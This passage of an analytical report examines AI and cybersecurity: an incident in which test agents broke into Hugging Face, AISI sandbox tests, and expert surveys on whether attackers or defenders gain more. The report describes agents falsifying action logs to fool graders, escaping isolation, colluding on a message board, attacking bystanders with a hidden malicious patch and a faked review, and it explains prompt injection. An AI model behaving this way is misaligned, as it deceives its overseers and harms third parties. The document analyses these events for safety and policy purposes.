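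Checking what the agents had done was difficult too. Some developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found altered results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All of these alterations were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. It also says that the agents were trying to deceive automated scorers, and that there was little sign of them trying to deceive people.

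The transcripts were so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. Laboratories that use AI to check AI will have the same problem.

### Safeguards that blocked defenders

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

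Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this analysis. It had to send them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen login details outside the company. Its account doesn't name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

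OpenAI's cyber classifiers also interfered with METR's investigation until OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. METR calls this access crucial to its work.

Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had left them on. The same kind of filter can therefore stop an attack and hinder the people investigating it. Developers can't just trust users who say they are defenders, because the spies of 2025 said the same.

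A developer can approve defenders in advance, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply for approval. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. That is reasonable for a technology company, but a small hospital is unlikely to have the equipment or staff to do this.

### Attacks on bystanders in British tests

In July 2026, some AI agents went after real targets on the internet during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses simulated company networks to test how far an AI can carry an attack. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two of these networks. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that no model had escaped, because it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

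The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Claude Mythos 5 carried out most of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some. In one case, an agent submitted a change containing a hidden attack to an open-source project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. This could fool a maintainer who relies on strangers to review patches.

AISI has since studied such behaviour entirely in simulation, using *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra is also better at hacking, so some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater willingness to attack.

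Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's announcement presents Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but that independent tests found that it went beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

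### How often this happens

AISI's finding about Astra applies only to its simulation, so a company can't use it to estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders during ordinary work with its safeguards on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't an isolated case, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many runs went well.

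Even within the Hugging Face case, the attack rate depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent. But METR also looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of those joined it. The agents encouraged one another, so their decisions to attack weren't independent. A laboratory that ran one agent at a time might see far fewer attacks.

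### The record of stolen weights

Case reports provide less evidence about the theft of model weights, the danger that is supposed to make security a precondition for other plans. RAND's count of one or two permanent leaks dates from 2024. OpenAI's agents took login details, data and code from Hugging Face. A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a laboratory may not notice a theft or may not want to announce it.

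The July incident shows how a laboratory's own AI could put the laboratory's model weights at risk. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of part of its research cloud, along with credentials for a service that stores the company's secrets. An outsider who took over those agents would have had the same access. OpenAI then moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

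### Minimal alignment and narrow tools

Supporters argue that an AI needs only minimal alignment to do security work, because people can specify the task without a theory of what is good. ExploitGym's tasks fit that description. They had clear instructions, and the agents recognized when they were breaking them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

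An AI that does this work therefore has to stay within its limits when it can't succeed, admit when it has failed, and refuse when other agents invite it to break the rules. These behaviors don't require views about justice, but OpenAI hadn't managed to train them reliably, so "minimal" alignment is harder to achieve than the word suggests.

Ordinary security work will often give an AI the same incentive. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic's scanner reported in curl turned out to be harmless bugs. An AI told to keep trying until it had a working exploit for each one would have faced dozens of impossible tasks.

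The best reply is that much of this work doesn't need a persistent agent with access to other systems. A tool can read one program on an isolated machine, return a report or a patch, and shut down. Anthropic's scanner already works in test environments without internet access. Time limits should also help, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

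OpenAI offers some evidence that tighter conditions reduce attacks on systems outside the task. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses for its coding product could cut these attacks to less than 1 per cent of their rate in the research set-up. This is the company's own result, and a small rate still matters when there are many agents. If 30 per cent of agents attacked in the research set-up, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.3 per cent, or 60 out of 20,000.

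The limits also have to work. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, but they could still reach one shared service and got out through it. OpenAI has since removed that service from the test environment and now requires two separate layers of network isolation around risky code.

Narrow tools work well for repairing shared software, where the AI needs little more than the code. They are much less useful for the constant attack testing that OpenAI plans for its own research network, because that AI has to look for ways past the controls. The laboratory then has to notice quickly when the AI goes too far. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But staff received the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

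## Surveys and official assessments of who gains

The Hugging Face break-in shows what AI agents can do, but a handful of cases can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. Several groups have surveyed experts or weighed the published evidence to find out, and most conclude that attackers gain more for now.

### What the Berkeley researchers compared

A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed comparison. They collected benchmark scores, reviewed published studies, tested AI agents and surveyed people who work on AI and security. Their evidence is from 2025 and earlier, before Mythos.

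The review divided attack and defence into stages and rated how far AI had got in each, from laboratory research to wide use. Criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people. Defenders used it mostly to test their systems and detect attacks, and much less to investigate and repair flaws. The review found no work on using AI to install fixes.

The benchmark scores are now out of date. In one test, GPT-4 was given pairs of nearly identical code samples, one with a flaw and one without, and judged both correctly only 13 per cent of the time. Models were also poor at attacking, with a best score of 22.5 per cent on a set of hacking exercises. The AI agents had trouble changing their plans and using specialised security tools, which the researchers thought mattered most for defence. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it completed.

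### Attacks on people and attacks on machines

The survey asked how effective AI is today at helping each side, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between 44 and 46 people answered each of these questions.

| Target | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| People | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The attackers' lead is much larger for attacks on people, such as fraud with faked voices and video. In one case the researchers cite, criminals in Hong Kong imitated a company's finance chief on a video call and stole $25 million. No software patch would have prevented this theft. The smaller gap, half a point on a five-point scale, is the one that matters for hardening software.

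The respondents also rated how much AI would help with each stage of defence over the next three to five years. They expected it to help most with detecting attacks (3.8) and least with installing fixes (3.1). This is consistent with the field records, in which organisations took weeks or months to install available patches.

### How the balance might change

The survey also asked 35 people to score the overall balance from 0 to 100, where 0 means only attackers benefit from AI, 50 means both sides benefit equally and 100 means only defenders benefit. The 95 per cent ranges in the table are calculated from the averages and spreads the researchers report.

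| Years ahead | Average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2 | 26 to 43 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 36 to 51 |
| 10 | 49.8 | 41 to 59 |

Only the two-year range falls entirely on the side of attackers gaining more. Even for that period, opinions varied a lot, and about 29 per cent of respondents expected defenders to gain more. One of them argued that AI could take over routine work, such as filtering fraudulent emails and quickly patching known flaws, and that most attacks target the weaknesses this work addresses.

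Of the 43 respondents who gave their experience in cybersecurity, 22 had three years or less and 14 had more than ten. The respondents knew more about AI, and 33 of 47 called themselves experts or very familiar with language models and agents. They may therefore have understood what the models could do better than they understood how organizations such as hospitals install patches.

The coverage objection was the most common reason respondents gave for expecting attackers to gain. Answers that relied on it repeated a theoretical argument, so they add little to the theory. Respondents' comments on how organisations behave are more useful. One respondent noted that defenders put reliability first and may take longer to trust AI with critical work.

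The Berkeley researchers add that an attacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can simply try again, but mistakes by a defender's AI can do harm. A missed attack may let an intruder in, and a false alarm may interrupt normal work. Suppose a hospital's AI wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the 100,000 connections on its network each day. Staff would have 100 interruptions to sort out daily, and might well switch the tool off.

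They also argue that most defensive skills, including patch writing, help attackers. This is convincing for finding flaws but weaker for patching. A model that writes good patches probably writes good exploits too, and a finished patch gives attackers a hint about the flaw, but the patch also protects whoever installs it.

The researchers have some stake in the subject. Dawn Song, the study's senior author, says in the 2025 talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that her group was the first to investigate deep learning for security, including for finding vulnerabilities. The study calls for more work on AI defences, which her field would do. This doesn't obviously bias the comparison towards attackers, though an alarming result strengthens the case for funding.

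### Assessments by official bodies and other experts

In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies also expect attackers to gain in the near term. They argue that AI can compress much of an attacker's work, such as studying a target and finding a way in, into fewer, quicker steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and AI can't shorten that work as easily. Over the longer term, they think AI could shift the balance towards defenders if investment and coordination continue.

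A family fund with no evident interest in the answer paid for the consultation. But the consultation draws on expert opinion and published research, including the Berkeley study, so the two aren't fully separate evidence. The National Academies also say there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyberattacks or to track how that changes, so their view of the balance is a judgement about likely causes.

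The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was more cautious. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and pointed to hurdles that slow defenders' adoption of AI. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* says the balance "keeps tilting toward attackers", but that is the outlet's interpretation. More than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries wrote the 221-page report, which reviews research by others, and a text that so many people have to accept is likely to be cautious. The report also came out in early February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

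In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent between then and 2027. It also expected a divide between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't. The centre is part of an intelligence agency, so it can use secret reports that outsiders can't check. It also has a reason to stress the danger, because part of its job is to persuade organisations to improve their defences.

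The centre judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" usually means a roughly 25 to 35 per cent chance, so one case doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The agents were also being tested without their usual safeguards, and most attackers don't get to use the most capable models that way.

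In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft dated 26 July, Rescorla (2026) judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. His reason is that AI models are effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, though he acknowledges some progress in using them to secure software. He estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, are six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. Rescorla doubted in 2004 that searching for flaws was worth the effort, so his conclusion about attackers is consistent with his long-held views.

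CSIS is more hopeful about what defenders could achieve. In a 2026 report, it argues that AI can transform American cyberdefence but "will not automatically bolster defenders". Organisations would have to harden their systems within months, and the government would have to set priorities and help pay for work on open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. CSIS concedes that the strongest results for AI defence still come from controlled tests and pilot projects. It also recommends more public and philanthropic money for outside experts to study AI models, which could benefit a think tank like CSIS.

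### When the defender's AI becomes a target

Rescorla and CSIS both warn of a risk in AI defence that counts of flaws and patches don't measure. A language model processes instructions and data in the same way, so an attacker who can feed it text may be able to give it instructions, a technique called *prompt injection*. For example, an intruder could name a file "routine backup, no need to report" in the hope that the AI checking the security records will ignore it.

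A defending AI can hardly avoid such text, because it has to read what attackers leave behind. The records that Hugging Face's agents analysed after the break-in, for example, included the attackers' commands. CSIS adds that an attacker might turn a defensive system against its owner, or feed it misleading data so it draws the wrong conclusions about the network.

Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely against this. Current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. That is a reason to prefer narrow tools, which suit the repair of shared software, to an AI administrator that controls a whole network.

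AI may also add new flaws while it removes old ones. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10 per cent of cases. If companies use AI to write far more software, defenders will have to find flaws faster just to keep the total from rising.

### Different periods and different defenders

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from asking about different periods or different defenders.

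| Assessment | Period | Main defenders considered | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley survey | Two, five and ten years ahead | Defenders in general | Attackers at first, then roughly even |
| British forecast | 2025 to 2027 | Organisations of all kinds | Attackers, especially against those that fall behind |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Early 2026 | Defenders worldwide | Uncertain |
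| National Academies | Near and longer term | American organisations | Attackers at first, later perhaps defenders |
| CSIS | The next few months and after | American government and business | Depends on how quickly defenders act |
| Rescorla | Mid-2026 and "some time" after | Software users in general | Attackers |

Rescorla and CSIS can both be right, since he describes the situation in July 2026 and CSIS describes what a large national effort could achieve. The National Academies and the Berkeley respondents also agree about the near term. They differ slightly about the long run, when the Academies think defenders could have the advantage and the average respondent expected the two sides to be nearly even.

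Most of these forecasts would be hard to prove wrong. "Near term" has no end date, and a score of 34 out of 100 doesn't correspond to any number of break-ins. A forecaster could instead predict how many organisations will suffer break-ins next year, or what share of exploited flaws system owners will patch within a week. People could check those predictions, though the results would also depend on things other than AI, such as how many criminals the police arrest.

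None of the six assessments is mainly about an AI laboratory defending its own model weights. A laboratory has skilled staff and can use its newest model before anyone else. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that large organisations have far more computing power and expertise than individual attackers, and can build several layers of defence. But a laboratory's likely opponent is a state, which also has plenty of computing power and expertise. The judgement that attackers gain for now therefore applies more directly to hardening common software than to securing the laboratories.

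### What experts can add

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 people who work in American national security, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the survey.

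The respondents saw AI's biggest opportunities in cybersecurity and intelligence. Misuse by adversaries worried them most, with 72 per cent placing it among the top three threats. They thought the most serious gaps in defence were slow responses, unsuitable laws and poor coordination, rather than a lack of technology.

Expert judgement adds most to tests and counts here. A controlled test can measure how well an AI writes a patch, and a field record can show that the patch took 43 days to install. People inside the organisations can explain the delay, which might have happened because two departments each thought the other was responsible. They can also describe attacks that their employers never made public. Their predictions about AI deserve less weight. In the Berkeley survey, respondents on average expected AI to be able to carry out a range of cyberattacks by itself in slightly more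 than two years, but models were completing long simulated attacks well before then.

None of these surveys included a question about which job early powerful AI should do first. The national security survey comes closest, but respondents who see a big opportunity in cybersecurity may not want it to come before alignment research. Clymer did put security in an order of preparations, but that was one writer's plan. A more useful survey would have respondents divide a fixed amount of AI labour among security, alignment research, forecasting and pandemic defence. It would also separate protecting laboratories from repairing everyone's software.

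Knowing who gains wouldn't settle which job should come first either. Someone who thinks attackers will gain more over the next two years might want defenders to start immediately, before the gap widens. Someone else with the same forecast might conclude that AI labour on patches is largely wasted until owners install them faster, and prefer to use it for alignment. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each extra hour of AI work reduces the harm, which none of these surveys covered.
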